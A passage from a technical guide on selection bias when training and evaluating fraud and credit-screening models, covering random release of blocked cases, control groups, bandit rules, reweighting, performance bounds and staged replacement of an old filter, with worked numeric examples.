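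The drawback is less precise estimates for the highest scores. Suppose the shop blocks 1,000 payments near the threshold, 25% of them fraudulent, and 1,000 with extreme scores, 95% of them fraudulent.

| Release rule | Released near threshold | Released at extreme scores | Frauds let through | Standard error near threshold | Standard error at extreme scores |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% everywhere | 50 | 50 | 60 | 6.1 points | 3.1 points |
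| 10% near threshold, 1% at extreme scores | 100 | 10 | about 35 | 4.3 points | 6.9 points |

The falling rule lets through far fewer frauds and gives a better estimate where the shop is deciding whether to move its threshold, but it raises the standard error of the total number of frauds from about 69 to 81. Stripe had a more extreme version of this problem when it first tracked precision and recall over a rolling 90 days. A payment released with a probability of one in 10,000 carries a weight of 10,000, so the estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window. A builder can avoid this by setting a minimum release probability. Even without this problem, the release probability must stay above zero, or the shop will never learn the outcomes of the highest-scoring payments.

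A fraudster whose card is declined may try it ten times in a row, and those attempts are not independent. Manapat therefore recommends making one random draw for the whole payment session. This also limits the harm, because with a separate 5% draw for each attempt, the fraudster would have a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

A company can test any number of new models and thresholds on one log, whereas an ordinary A/B test compares only the versions the company deploys. Manapat suggests bootstrapping to measure the uncertainty in the estimates of precision and recall. The builder draws a new sample of the same size from the log with replacement, recalculates both measures, and repeats this about 1,000 times. A wider spread in the results means more uncertainty.

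### Booking.com's control group

Booking.com uses a control group, a small random share of all its traffic, to obtain outcomes representative of that traffic. Tax and colleagues say the usual practice is to always approve a certain percentage of transactions, regardless of what the fraud system would have decided. The outcomes need no weights because every kind of case has the same chance of selection.

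A control group is simple, but it yields few outcomes from rare groups. If the shop put 1% of its payments in a control group, it would get 1,000 outcomes, but only 20 from D. The control group would contain about ten frauds, about six of them in D. Tax and colleagues say that knowingly letting fraud through has a high cost, but they give no figure.

In *Challenging Gradient Boosted Decision Trees with Tabular Transformers for Fraud Detection*, the company's researchers asked what to do with the rest of the data. This was tens of millions of records with known outcomes, 10 to 100 times as many as in the control group. They tested on control-group cases from later months and measured average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and runs from 0 to 1.

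| Model | Outcomes used for training | Average precision |
|---|---|---:|
| LightGBM | Control group | 0.471 |
| LightGBM | Control group and other records | 0.441 |
| LightGBM | The same, reweighted | 0.442 |
| Large transformer, no pretraining | Control group | 0.454 |
| Large transformer, pretrained on all records | Control group | 0.491 |

Adding the biased records made LightGBM, a widely used gradient boosting program, perform worse, even though they multiplied the training data. Reweighting hardly helped. The researchers had estimated each record's chance of having a known outcome and capped the resulting weights, so either the cap or hidden information could explain the failure.

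The transformer, a type of neural network best known from language models, used the biased records differently. During pretraining, the researchers replaced about 40% of each record's feature values with values from other records and trained the network to identify the replaced values and restore the originals. This taught it how the features relate to one another without using any outcomes. They then used only the control group to train it to detect fraud. A second form of pretraining, which used the biased outcomes to place frauds close together in the network's representation, did almost as well, at 0.488.

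The gain over LightGBM is modest and comes from one company's confidential data. A smaller transformer gained little from pretraining, rising from 0.463 to 0.469. Trained on 60% to 70% of the control group, the large pretrained network roughly matched LightGBM trained on all of it. The company could therefore release fewer cases for the same performance, which may matter more to a business than the gain in performance. With only 5% to 10% of the control group, however, every model did poorly and LightGBM did best.

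### Rules that favour uncertain cases

The shop chooses a control group without using what it has already learned. Multi-armed bandit methods adjust which cases to approve as outcomes arrive, balancing the use of current knowledge against gathering more. Tax and colleagues single out optimism in the face of uncertainty, which favours approving cases whose expected cost is low or whose cost estimate is most uncertain.

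For the shop, an optimistic rule could release a payment if the lowest plausible fraud rate for its group is below 20%. With no outcomes from D, the lowest plausible rate is zero, so the rule releases every payment there. If outcomes arrive immediately, then after 100 payments with 30 frauds the plausible range is about 21% to 40%, and the rule stops releasing payments from D. If outcomes take weeks, all 2,000 payments in D, including 600 frauds, could go through before the shop learns anything. So the builder has to limit how many payments the rule can release while their outcomes are still unknown.

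Thompson sampling spreads releases out by randomizing them. For each payment, the program draws a fraud rate at random from the range it considers plausible, giving likelier rates a higher chance, and releases the payment if the draw is below 20%. If the program starts by treating every fraud rate for group D as equally likely, each payment in the group has a 20% chance of release. Once the program has seen 30 frauds in 100 payments, that chance falls below 1%. The program can calculate and record this probability, so the outcomes can still be reweighted. An optimistic rule like the one above gives every payment a release probability of zero or one, which can't be used for reweighting.

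Random decisions also help keep mistakes from becoming permanent. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) cites a 2020 result by Kilbertus and colleagues that policies must explore through random actions to avoid making existing bias worse. A shop that uses Thompson sampling should still set a minimum release rate. If fraudsters abandon D next year and the release rate has fallen almost to zero, the shop will take a long time to find out.

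Standard bandit theory does not quite fit screening. Tax and colleagues point out that approving a transaction shows what would have happened under either decision, while blocking it shows nothing. They consider it an open question whether the usual strategies are still best under these conditions.

### Harm, law and fraudsters who notice

The losses from the experiment may fall on someone other than the organisation that runs it. When a cardholder disputes a payment, Manapat explains, the card processor takes the money back from the business that made the sale. A payment platform that releases suspicious payments therefore risks the money of the businesses it serves, unless it compensates them. In lending, the borrower can suffer as well. Most of the applicants whom Monedo approved at random fell far behind on their payments, which can leave people with debts and a damaged credit record.

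The shop can reduce the harm by releasing fewer of the large blocked payments. If it releases only those up to 200 euros, however, it learns no outcomes for larger ones, and the model has to extrapolate to them. Releasing payments with a probability that falls with the amount but never reaches zero avoids this, but gives a few payments very large weights. The shop could also delay shipping released orders so that some fraud notices arrive before the goods leave. It would then have to check that the delay does not make customers cancel, because the outcomes of cancelled orders would be lost.

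An organisation cannot randomly let through cases that the law requires it to block. Their outcomes therefore stay unknown, but the new model does not need to screen them while the legal duty remains in force.

According to Tax and colleagues, fraudsters change a blocked attack until it succeeds, and sometimes retry old ones to check whether the system still stops them. A release can look like a gap in the defences and attract more attempts. The shop can make the random draw once per card or customer and keep the result for a fixed period, so that repeated attempts don't get new draws. It also needs a limit on total losses, because a fraudster with 1,000 stolen cards would get about 50 payments through at a release rate of 5%. If the limit ends the releases early, the shop has to record this, since the release probability is zero from then on.

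### Blocked content that reviewers can still judge

Some blocked cases can be labeled without letting them through. Valdrighi and colleagues' paper on fairness distinguishes between labels that exist for every case but remain hidden and labels that exist only if the case is accepted. Whether a comment breaks a site's rules is of the first kind, and whether a borrower repays a loan is of the second. When a filter blocks a comment or a chatbot prompt, the text is still available, so reviewers can read and label a random sample of blocked texts without publishing or answering them.

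Suppose a comment filter blocks 10,000 comments a week. Reviewers read a random 400 and find that 60 of them, or 15%, break no rule. The site can then estimate that the filter wrongly blocked about 1,500 comments that week, with a 95% margin of error of about 350 either way. Reviewers can also read more of the comments near the filter's threshold, if the site weights each sampled comment by one over its chance of selection, as with released payments. Checking blocked comments mainly takes reviewers' time, so the site can sample extreme scores more heavily than a shop could.

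Approved texts need sampling too, because a harmful comment can stay online without anyone reporting it, whereas a cardholder usually disputes a fraudulent payment. Samory's Reddit study showed the risk of treating unreviewed comments as approved. Reviewers should not see the filter's decision, since it could influence their judgement.

A reviewer can determine whether a prompt asks for something the rules forbid, but not whether the user would have caused harm with the answer. To find out whether the chatbot would have given a dangerous answer, the organisation can run the prompt in a closed test system and have reviewers assess the answer there.

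### Following up rejected cases and asking experts

Some outcomes happen whether or not the organisation takes part, such as a rejected applicant's repayment of another lender's loan. In a more direct case from *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (Kamat, 2026), an automated trading program rejects most of the crypto tokens it considers, but their prices continue to move, and a separate program can record them.

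Even in this favourable setting, only 1,455 of 2,997 rejections (49%) had a matching follow-up record. A correction from October 2026 traces the gaps to the tracking program. About a quarter of the rejections happened before it took its first sample. It also kept only one record per token, so a second rejection of the same token ended the follow-up of the first. A lender or shop can avoid both faults by starting the follow-up before it needs the data and keeping a separate record for each decision rather than one per customer. The data come from one independent researcher and cover a single market for less than nine days, so the coverage figure is weak evidence about other fields. Kamat also notes that a price recorded after a rejection may differ from the price the trading program would have got, because its own order could have moved the market.

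If an outcome never occurred, the remaining option is to ask experts what would have happened. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could observe whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors had withdrawn life support or another fatal condition had intervened. Three to five experts reviewed each of these patients and estimated their chance of recovery.

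The researchers trained neural networks on nine basic facts about each patient, such as age and the initial heart rhythm, and varied how closely the predictions had to follow the experts. For patients with known outcomes, they measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome.

| Network | Average gap from the experts | Brier score on known outcomes | AUROC on known outcomes |
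|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Known outcomes only | 0.410 | 0.116 | 0.882 |
| Moderate agreement with experts | 0.122 | 0.230 | 0.883 |
| Strong agreement with experts | 0.053 | 0.407 | 0.884 |

All three networks rank patients with known outcomes equally well, but their probabilities differ greatly. The strongest agreement produces a Brier score of 0.407, worse than the 0.25 from giving every patient a 50% chance. Part of this comes from the training method, which also gave extra weight to patients with known poor outcomes in the second and third networks. Another likely reason is that the networks had less information than the experts, who read case summaries, and the doctors, who saw the patients. The networks had only nine features to tell the two groups apart, so lowering the predictions for one group also lowered them for the other.

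Shen and colleagues do not treat the experts' estimates as true outcomes, and a shop should be equally careful with its fraud analysts' opinions of blocked payments. The shop can check their judgement by releasing some blocked payments at random, asking the analysts to assess them before the outcomes arrive, and later comparing their estimates with what happened. If the estimates prove accurate, the shop can rely more on the analysts and release fewer payments.

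### Labels from alerts alone

Fraud investigators supply labels quickly, but usually only for the cases a model has flagged. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues) describes a system that authorises card transactions, then alerts investigators to the most suspicious. The investigators phone the cardholders and can check about 100 cards a day. All other transactions count as honest if no cardholder has disputed them after a set period, such as a month.

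A model trained only on alerts learns to separate frauds from other suspicious transactions, so it may be unreliable on the ordinary ones that make up most of the traffic. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found that importance weighting did not correct this. One probable reason is a lack of overlap. If the system alerts only on the highest-ranked transactions each day, investigators never label the rest, and reweighting the labeled transactions cannot make up for the missing ones.

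They therefore train two models, one on the investigators' recent labels and the other on the older, complete records, and average the two fraud probabilities. Keeping the models separate prevents millions of older labels from outweighing the few recent ones, which matters because fraudsters change their methods. The older records cover every authorised transaction, so they correct the bias from the alerts, but not the bias from the rules that refuse some transactions before authorisation.

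Asking investigators to check a few randomly chosen transactions would give a fairer sample, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues think they would ignore such requests. Every check of a probably honest transaction leaves less time for suspicious ones. Tax and colleagues, however, describe a fraud department that occasionally investigates uncertain cases. An organisation that wants these labels will probably have to reserve some of its investigators' time for them and not judge that work by the number of frauds found.

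### Repeated retraining without new outcomes

Random release has to continue after the new model replaces the old filter. Suppose the shop learns the true fraud rate in D, installs a logistic regression that blocks the whole group, and stops releasing blocked payments at random. The next training set then contains no outcomes from D, so the retrained regression extrapolates a risk of 17% and releases the group. After 600 frauds, the next model estimates the risk at about 29% and blocks D again. The shop would keep alternating between blocking and releasing D. Permanently releasing a random 5% of blocked payments, with the right weights, would keep the estimate at about 29%.

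Manapat tells a similar story about a company that trains a model at the end of 2013 and another in the same way a year later. The second model does much worse because the first has been blocking the frauds that the second would have learned from. He presents this as a scenario and gives no measurements.

The damage can also be stable and invisible. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with a lender who sees only two kinds of applicant. Nine in ten have x = −1, one in ten has x = 1, and every one of them would repay. The lender's model has a single parameter θ between 0 and some maximum B. It estimates the probability of repayment as

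1 / (1 + e^(−θx))

and accepts anyone with an estimate of at least 50%. If the lender knew all outcomes, the average loss would be

0.9 × log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 × log(1 + e^(−θ))

This rises with θ, so the best choice is θ = 0, which gives everyone 50% and accepts them all. But if the lender starts with any θ above zero, it accepts only applicants with x = 1, all of whom repay. On those records the loss falls as θ grows, so retraining moves θ to B and keeps it there. The lender keeps rejecting 90% of applicants, all of whom would repay, while its own records contain no defaults.

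The model is deliberately too simple to represent the fact that everyone repays. A better model could learn this from all the outcomes, but the accepted applicants' outcomes would still not show how the rejected applicants would behave.

*Prisoners of Their Own Devices* simulates an organisation that keeps the blocked cases and labels them all as fraud. The simulation used more than 500,000 applications to open an account at a large bank, about 1% of them fraudulent. In each round, the researchers set the threshold so that the model appeared to flag 5% of honest applicants. That figure left out honest applicants flagged in earlier rounds, because they were now labelled as fraud. Among older applicants, the true share of honest people flagged rose from 8% in the first round to 30% in the last.

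Such errors can accumulate. If each new model repeats its predecessor's false alarms and adds 5% of the remaining honest applicants, the fourth model flags 18.5% of all honest applicants, although the rate measured from its records is still 5%. Setting a separate threshold for each age group did not stop the groups' true rates from diverging. Discarding older records seemed to bring the apparent and true rates closer together but widened the difference between age groups. With repeated reject inference, Scarone and Baeza-Yates saw recall collapse while accuracy rose.

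Valdrighi and colleagues propose a more cautious way to retrain. Their method uses the actual loss for accepted applicants and a worst-case loss for rejected ones. Suppose a rejected applicant's probability of repayment lies somewhere between l and u. Write ℓ₁ for the model's loss if the applicant would repay and ℓ₀ for its loss if not. The worst-case loss is

ℓ₀ + log(e^(l(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)) + e^(u(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)))

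which is never below the true average loss, as long as the limits are right. To find the limits, the method assumes that the probability changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two applicants' features. An applicant close to many accepted ones then gets a narrow range, and one far from all of them gets a wide range. As successive models accept different people, the ranges can only shrink.

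The method was tested in a simulated lending market with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, where lending decisions changed people's credit scores. It performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome known, and its models stayed closer to those retrained models than models trained only on accepted applicants did. A doubly robust method diverged, perhaps because decisions by a fixed threshold violate its assumptions.

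The main test assumed that the lender knew L. Setting L 50% too high or too low hardly changed the loss, but the simulated risk varied smoothly with the credit score, and the shop's fraud risk does not vary smoothly. With the filter closed, changing one feature moves the observed fraud rate by at most 1.9 points, from 0.1% in A to 2% in B. If the shop used 1.9 points as L, it would estimate the fraud rate in D at below 3%, but the true rate rises by 29 points from C to D.

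Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that L cannot be estimated from accepted cases alone when decisions follow a fixed threshold. In a further experiment, they estimated it from a small set of applicants accepted at random.

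## Testing the new model on the population it must screen

Builders usually test a model on cases held out from training. If an old filter selected the data, the held-out cases were all approved too, so they have the same gaps as the training data. The closed filter's records contain no payments from group D, so a model that blocks D and a model that releases everything get identical test results. Schubert and colleagues note that medical researchers have long studied a similar problem, called verification bias, which arises when only selected patients receive the definitive test.

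Statistician David Hand's talk *So you think you have all the data?* (2016) gives an example from lending. Among people who had received a county court judgment (a British court order, typically for debt) in the past 26 weeks, 22.7% were good customers in the whole population, compared with 44.6% in the data used to build the scorecard. A model that predicted 45% for this group would pass a test on held-out records from that data, but its prediction would be about twice the actual rate in the whole population.

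### Comparing the new model with the old filter

The graded filter stopped 710 of the 960 frauds, a recall of 74%. By definition, it caught none of the 250 frauds among the payments it approved, so any new model that flags even one of them looks better on those payments.

The table compares the filter with three simple alternatives. As before, the cost is four units for each missed fraud and one for each blocked honest payment.

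| Policy | Recall, approved payments | Recall, all payments | Precision, all payments | Cost in units |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Graded filter | 0% | 74% | 6.5% | 11,190 |
| Block only B | 40% | 21% | 2% | 12,840 |
| Block only D | 12% | 62.5% | 30% | 2,840 |
| Release everything | 0% | 0% | none flagged | 3,840 |

Blocking only B gives the highest recall among approved payments but costs the most across all payments. The graded filter blocks so many honest customers in B and C that releasing every payment would cost less. Beating the old filter is therefore a low standard here, and a new model should also beat a simple rule such as blocking D.

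Comparing how well the two scores rank the approved cases is still unfair to the old score. Hand describes two equally good credit scorecards, each with an AUROC of 0.92 among all applicants. On each, good applicants score 2 on average and bad ones 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.73 within each class. If the lender accepts only applicants who score above 1 on the old scorecard, the AUROC among those accepted is about 0.80 for the old scorecard and 0.83 for the new one. This happens because the lender has removed everyone with a low old score, including the bad applicants who were easiest to identify with the old scorecard, but only some of those with low new scores. If the correlation were 0.2, the new scorecard's AUROC among accepted applicants would be 0.90.

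Hand and Adams (2011), in *Selection Bias in Credit Scorecard Evaluation*, found the same effect in personal loans from a major UK bank. They built a scorecard with 6 variables and kept the 80% of test customers it scored highest. On those customers, it had an AUROC of 0.633, against 0.661 for a new scorecard with 15 variables. On the full test data, the old scorecard was slightly better, at 0.681 against 0.676. The difference is small, but a bank that relied on the selected customers would have replaced its scorecard unnecessarily.

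In card fraud, the bias can favour the existing system instead. Hand and Crowder (2012), in *Overcoming selectivity bias in evaluating new fraud detection systems for revolving credit operations*, explain that the card company closes an account when the existing system detects fraud, but not when the new one does. Suppose fraudsters take over 400 accounts and try two payments on each. Both systems have an independent 50% chance of detecting each fraudulent payment, so either would catch 300 accounts if it ran alone. The new system, tested on the payments recorded while the existing one was running, flags 200 accounts at the first payment. Of the 200 it misses, the existing system has already closed 100, so only 100 have a second payment on record, and the new system flags 50 of those. It therefore appears to catch only 250 accounts, although it is as good as the existing system.

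Hand and Crowder developed estimators that avoid this bias. A simpler check is to compare the systems only on the first fraudulent payment of each account, which both systems always receive. In the example, each system catches half of these first payments. The check does not measure differences in how well the systems recognise later payments.

The existing system also benefits if the organisation labels every blocked case as fraud, as in the simulation from *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*. These labels would raise the graded filter's measured precision from 6.5% to 100%. The measured recall of the rule that blocks only D would fall from 62.5% to 17%, because the organisation would count thousands of honest payments in B and C as frauds the rule had missed.

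### Weighted tests

Random release gives the most reliable test, because the exact weights are recorded. With the graded filter's weights, the rule that blocks D has an estimated recall of 600 / 960 = 62.5% and an estimated precision of 600 / 2,000 = 30%. Both match the true values in the table above. Bootstrapping would give 95% intervals of roughly 54% to 70% for recall and 21% to 39% for precision.

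If several attempts come from the same customer, the builder should resample customers rather than individual payments. The bootstrap also fails when a group has no observed frauds. Had the filter approved only 10 payments in D, there would be a 3% chance that none was fraudulent. In that case, no resample would contain a fraud from D, and the interval for the group's fraud rate would contain only zero. The upper limit from an exact binomial calculation would be 26%.

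To check calibration, the builder sorts the payments into bands of predicted risk and compares the weighted average prediction in each band with the weighted fraud rate. The 100 approved payments in D give a plausible range of about 21% to 40% for its fraud rate. That range excludes the 17% that the logistic regression extrapolated behind the closed filter, but includes the 22.5% that the unweighted regression predicted behind the graded filter. The builder cannot test the model on payments used to train it, and if the shop keeps half of the 100 for the test, the standard error of D's fraud rate rises from 4.6 to 6.5 percentage points.

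Without random release, the test depends on estimated weights, and hidden information can make those weights misleading. On cases the informed filter approved, a weighted test would give the rule that blocks D a precision of 3% and a recall of 14%. The shop might then reject a rule that would stop most of its fraud.

If overlap holds and the filter used no hidden information, weights can also help the builder choose between models. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, adapt the usual method of repeatedly holding out part of the data:

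1. Divide the approved cases into, for example, ten parts.
2. Train the model on nine parts and calculate its loss on each case in the tenth.
3. Multiply each loss by the case's weight.
4. Repeat until every part has been held out once, then average the weighted losses.

According to *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, the ordinary, unweighted score is heavily biased under covariate shift. With the graded filter, it would favour the wrong version of the additive logistic regression. The logarithmic loss, summed over approved payments, is on average about 3 lower for the unweighted regression, which predicts 22.5% for D. When the loss is weighted, the total is about 24 lower for the weighted regression, which predicts 29%.

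The weighted comparison is right on average but noisy. Almost all of the difference between the two scores comes from the 100 payments in D, and the standard error of that difference is about 31. Even with both regressions held fixed, the worse one would get the better weighted score about one time in five. A builder should therefore report the uncertainty of the difference between two models along with which one scored better.

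A doubly robust estimate can reduce this noise when the features help predict the loss. Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, first estimate h(x), the average loss of the tested model on cases with features x. Their formula is for a separate target group. For approved cases that belong to the screened population, the corresponding estimate is

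average loss = [Σ over all arrivals of h(x) + Σ over approved cases of (loss − h(x)) / P(approved | x)] / number of arrivals

Only one of h(x) and the approval probabilities has to be right, as with the doubly robust count of frauds. The tested model itself can be wrong.

For the squared gap between a prediction g and a yes/no outcome, the builder needs only an estimate m(x) of the true risk:

h(x) = m(x) × (1 − g)² + (1 − m(x)) × g²

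If g is 17% and the true risk is 30%, as in D, the average loss is 0.227. If the builder instead uses the tested model's own 17% for m(x), the estimated loss is only 0.141. With overlap, the weighted errors on approved cases correct this underestimate. In a closed region nothing corrects it, so the model is in effect tested against its own predictions.

Morrison and colleagues let the evaluation use features that the tested model does not. This is useful if the old filter used a field that the new model may not use, because the approval probabilities can still depend on that field. They also show that the estimate allows valid confidence intervals with flexible machine-learning methods, whereas weighting alone generally does not. They applied the method to a lung cancer model built on trial data, and their target population was everyone in the US who is eligible for screening.

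The method does not always work well in practice. On the randomly approved loans in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, it estimated the bad rate far less accurately than Bayesian evaluation did.

### Bounds on performance

Behind the closed filter, no weights can show how well a rule that blocks D would perform. The weighted records put the frauds in A, B and C at 360, all of which the rule misses. Let F be the unknown number of frauds among the 2,000 payments in D. Then

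recall = F / (F + 360)

Recall is 0 if D contains no fraud and 2,000 / 2,360, or 85%, if every payment in D is fraudulent. Precision can be anywhere from 0 to 100%. If the fraud team is sure that between 2% and 50% of the payments in D are fraudulent, then F is between 40 and 1,000, and recall is between 10% and 74%.

The shop can be certain how two policies compare even when it is unsure how well each performs. The closed filter also blocks all of D, so its recall is (F + 140) / (F + 360), or between 39% and 91%. This range overlaps with the new rule's, yet the filter's recall is higher for every F. Its cost is also higher for every F, because the policies differ only in B and C, where the filter blocks 8,860 honest payments to stop 140 frauds, a net cost of 8,860 − 4 × 140 = 8,300 units. The shop could therefore switch from the closed filter to a rule that blocks only D without knowing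 D's fraud rate. It should calculate bounds on the difference directly, since checking whether the two ranges overlap would not reveal these consistent differences.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* applies a similar idea to accuracy and fairness together. It measures accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by how similar two groups' rates of each decision are. It tests whether at least one possible set of missing outcomes would place the current system among the best available trade-offs, without assuming anything about how cases were selected. If none would, the method constructs a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

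The shop's rule is such an alternative if the two groups are customers with home cards and customers with foreign cards. It makes 4,800 fewer errors on home cards and 3,920 fewer on foreign cards than the closed filter, whatever the fraud rate in D. It also narrows the gap between the groups' blocking rates from 54 percentage points to 20. When selection depends only on recorded features and overlap holds, the paper's method can estimate the whole set of best trade-offs and test hypotheses about it, for any measure of loss. The October 2026 draft contains no empirical application, so the method's usefulness on real records is still unknown.

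*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) bounds a model's conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) instead of its average loss. At the 95% level, CVaR is the average loss on the worst 5% of cases. The method limits the odds of a bad outcome among hidden cases to between 1/Γ and Γ (gamma) times the odds among observed cases with the same features. The user chooses Γ, and Γ = 1 means that the filter used no hidden information. For the informed filter, Γ = 3 would allow a fraud rate of 1% to 8.5% among blocked payments in D. Allowing for the true rate of 31% would take a Γ of about 15.

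Mansouri applied this to LendingClub's 390,644 loan applications from 2012, of which 53,367 led to loans with a known result. On accepted loans, a logistic regression that gave defaults double weight had the lowest CVaR of three models, at 0.661. When the estimate covered all applicants, with Γ = 1, it had the highest, at 0.813, compared with 0.805 for ordinary logistic regression and 0.733 for gradient boosting, so two of the three pairwise rankings reversed.

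The reversal is a reason for caution about testing on accepted loans, but it does not establish which model is best. None of the 180,903 applicants with a recorded credit score below 660 received a loan. The estimates for their applications, 46% of the total, come from a regression fitted to the loans LendingClub made. The paper's theory assumes overlap, which fails for these applications.

A second experiment used only loans with known results and hid about 55% of those results in 20 different ways, with a true Γ of 3. At the 95% level, with Γ set to 3, the method ranked 37 of 60 pairs of models correctly and left the other 23 undecided. With Γ set to 1, which assumes no hidden information, it ranked all 120 pairs across two levels but got 16 wrong.

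The method can also choose which missing outcomes to obtain first. It favours cases where the outcome is most uncertain and would change the extreme losses most, relative to the cost of obtaining it. In the experiment, revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty, compared with 16% for a random choice. This works only for outcomes that already exist somewhere, and a lender cannot look up the repayment of a loan it never made. CVaR also needs to be paired with a second measure, because a model that predicts 50% for everyone always has a CVaR of 0.25, lower than any of the fitted models, although it is useless for deciding whom to approve.

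*A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) calculates a worst-case loss when the builder has full population data for only some of the features that influenced selection. For the others, the builder needs population averages and variances, plus the full values among selected cases. The method reweights by the features with full population data, then assumes the least favourable values of the rest.

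Suppose the age of the customer's email address influenced approval, but the shop stored it only for approved payments. If approved payments in D have a fraud rate of 20% with new addresses and 2% with old ones, the worst case is that nearly all incoming payments in D have new addresses. Up to 20% of the payments would then be fraudulent if the shop released the group. Liu and colleagues report that their bound was close to the true loss in experiments on synthetic data, health records with simulated selection and hospital records with real selection. But the method needs every combination of features and outcomes in the population to also appear among the selected cases, so it could not bound the risk of the unconfirmed payments behind the informed filter.

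### Replacing the old filter in stages

Before the switch, the shop can run the new model silently, scoring every payment while the old filter still decides which to approve. Commercial software supports this. For example, DataRobot's *Challengers* describes models that "shadow" the one in use and replay its predictions. The shop can use a silent run to find technical faults and count how often the model and the filter disagree, but it learns outcomes only for payments that the old filter approves.

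| Old filter | New model | Outcome in a silent run | Effect of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | Known | None |
| Approves | Blocks | Known | Fewer frauds and fewer honest sales, both measurable |
| Blocks | Approves | Unknown | More frauds and more honest sales, neither measurable |
| Blocks | Blocks | Unknown | None |

The third row therefore needs a live test. Suppose the shop plans to replace the closed filter with the decision tree that predicts a fraud rate of 2% in D, so no payment reaches the 20% threshold. The filter and the tree disagree on 11,000 payments in every 100,000: 5,000 in B, 4,000 in C and 2,000 in D. An immediate switch would let through 740 additional frauds before the shop noticed.

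The shop could start by letting the new model decide a random 2% of these disagreements, or 220 payments. The tree predicts about 4 frauds among them, but at the true rates there would be about 15. A limit of 11 frauds, set in advance, would stop this model nearly nine times in ten, but would stop a model whose predictions were correct only about once in 800 trials. Separate limits for each group would be better, since 12 of the roughly 15 expected frauds would be among the 40 payments in D.

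If the outcomes are acceptable, the shop can raise the share to 10%, then 50%, and finally retire the old filter. It has to wait for outcomes before each increase and limit the total value at risk in the meantime. FICO's *The Benefits of Champion/Challenger Testing in Decision Management* recommends such contained tests and warns that small ones can mislead unless the organisation enlarges the sample or runs them longer. FICO sells decision software, so its article is advice rather than evidence.

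When the law or the product rules out releasing suspicious cases, staff can label them by hand, although *Virtual Control Group* (2022) warns that this is laborious and extremely noisy. If the labels are unusable, the old rule should stay in place for those cases.

A small test can also underestimate the eventual fraud rate. *Threat domain partitioning and sorted rejection labeling*, a paper from the identity-verification company Persona, points out that blocking deters some fraudsters altogether. They may return once the old filter is removed, but a 2% release is unlikely to attract many of them. This is another reason to keep taking random samples after the switch.

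Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, gives a rule for deciding whether such samples are recent enough. Deng proves that past outcomes alone cannot guarantee the current risk, because today's payments could behave differently. The organisation must state in advance how fast the risk might change. The system may then decide a range of scores automatically only if

upper limit on the past error rate + possible change per week × average age of the outcomes in weeks ≤ permitted error rate

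Suppose the shop permits 1% fraud among automatically approved payments. A random sample of 600 contains no fraud, which gives a 95% upper limit of 0.5% on the fraud rate. If the risk can rise by 0.05 percentage points a week and the outcomes are 8 weeks old on average, the limit becomes 0.9%, and the shop may continue. At 12 weeks, the limit becomes 1.1%, and staff must review the payments again. Deng's full method uses stricter limits to allow for testing many thresholds and dates.

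With simulated audits on three data sets and no change in risk, this method automated 67% to 84% of decisions. Staff still had to review 24% to 46% of cases, including audits of automated ones. Too few audits delayed automation, and too many eventually used up the staff time automation was meant to save.

### Accepting or refusing the model

A model can pass for some kinds of case and fail for others. The shop could let a new model judge A, B and C and keep the old block on D until it has outcomes for D. The person responsible should accept the model for each part of the population only if the answer to every question below is yes for that part.

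1. Does the test describe the cases the model will judge after the switch, including those the old filter now blocks?
2. Does each important kind of case have enough outcomes to test the decision, or does the decision hold at both ends of the bounds?
3. Has someone who knows the old filter explained its exceptions? If hidden information remains possible, do the test outcomes come from random release, or does the decision survive a plausible limit on its strength?
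4. Did the builder keep the test cases out of training and wait long enough for their outcomes?
5. Do the weights in each group add up to the number of arrivals, and does the report give intervals for precision, recall and calibration?
6. Does the new model beat both the old filter and a simple rule on the same weighted cases, at the organisation's own costs?
7. Is there a staged plan with a loss limit, a way back to the old filter and continued random release?

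Article 10 of the EU AI Act also requires training, validation and testing data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Providers must examine the data for possible biases and identify gaps that could prevent compliance. Annex III lists systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud, so this listing covers a lender's scorecard but not the shop's fraud model. The duties were due to apply to systems listed in Annex III from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). A lender whose records contain only accepted applicants will have to consider whether those records are representative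 enough of everyone who applies.
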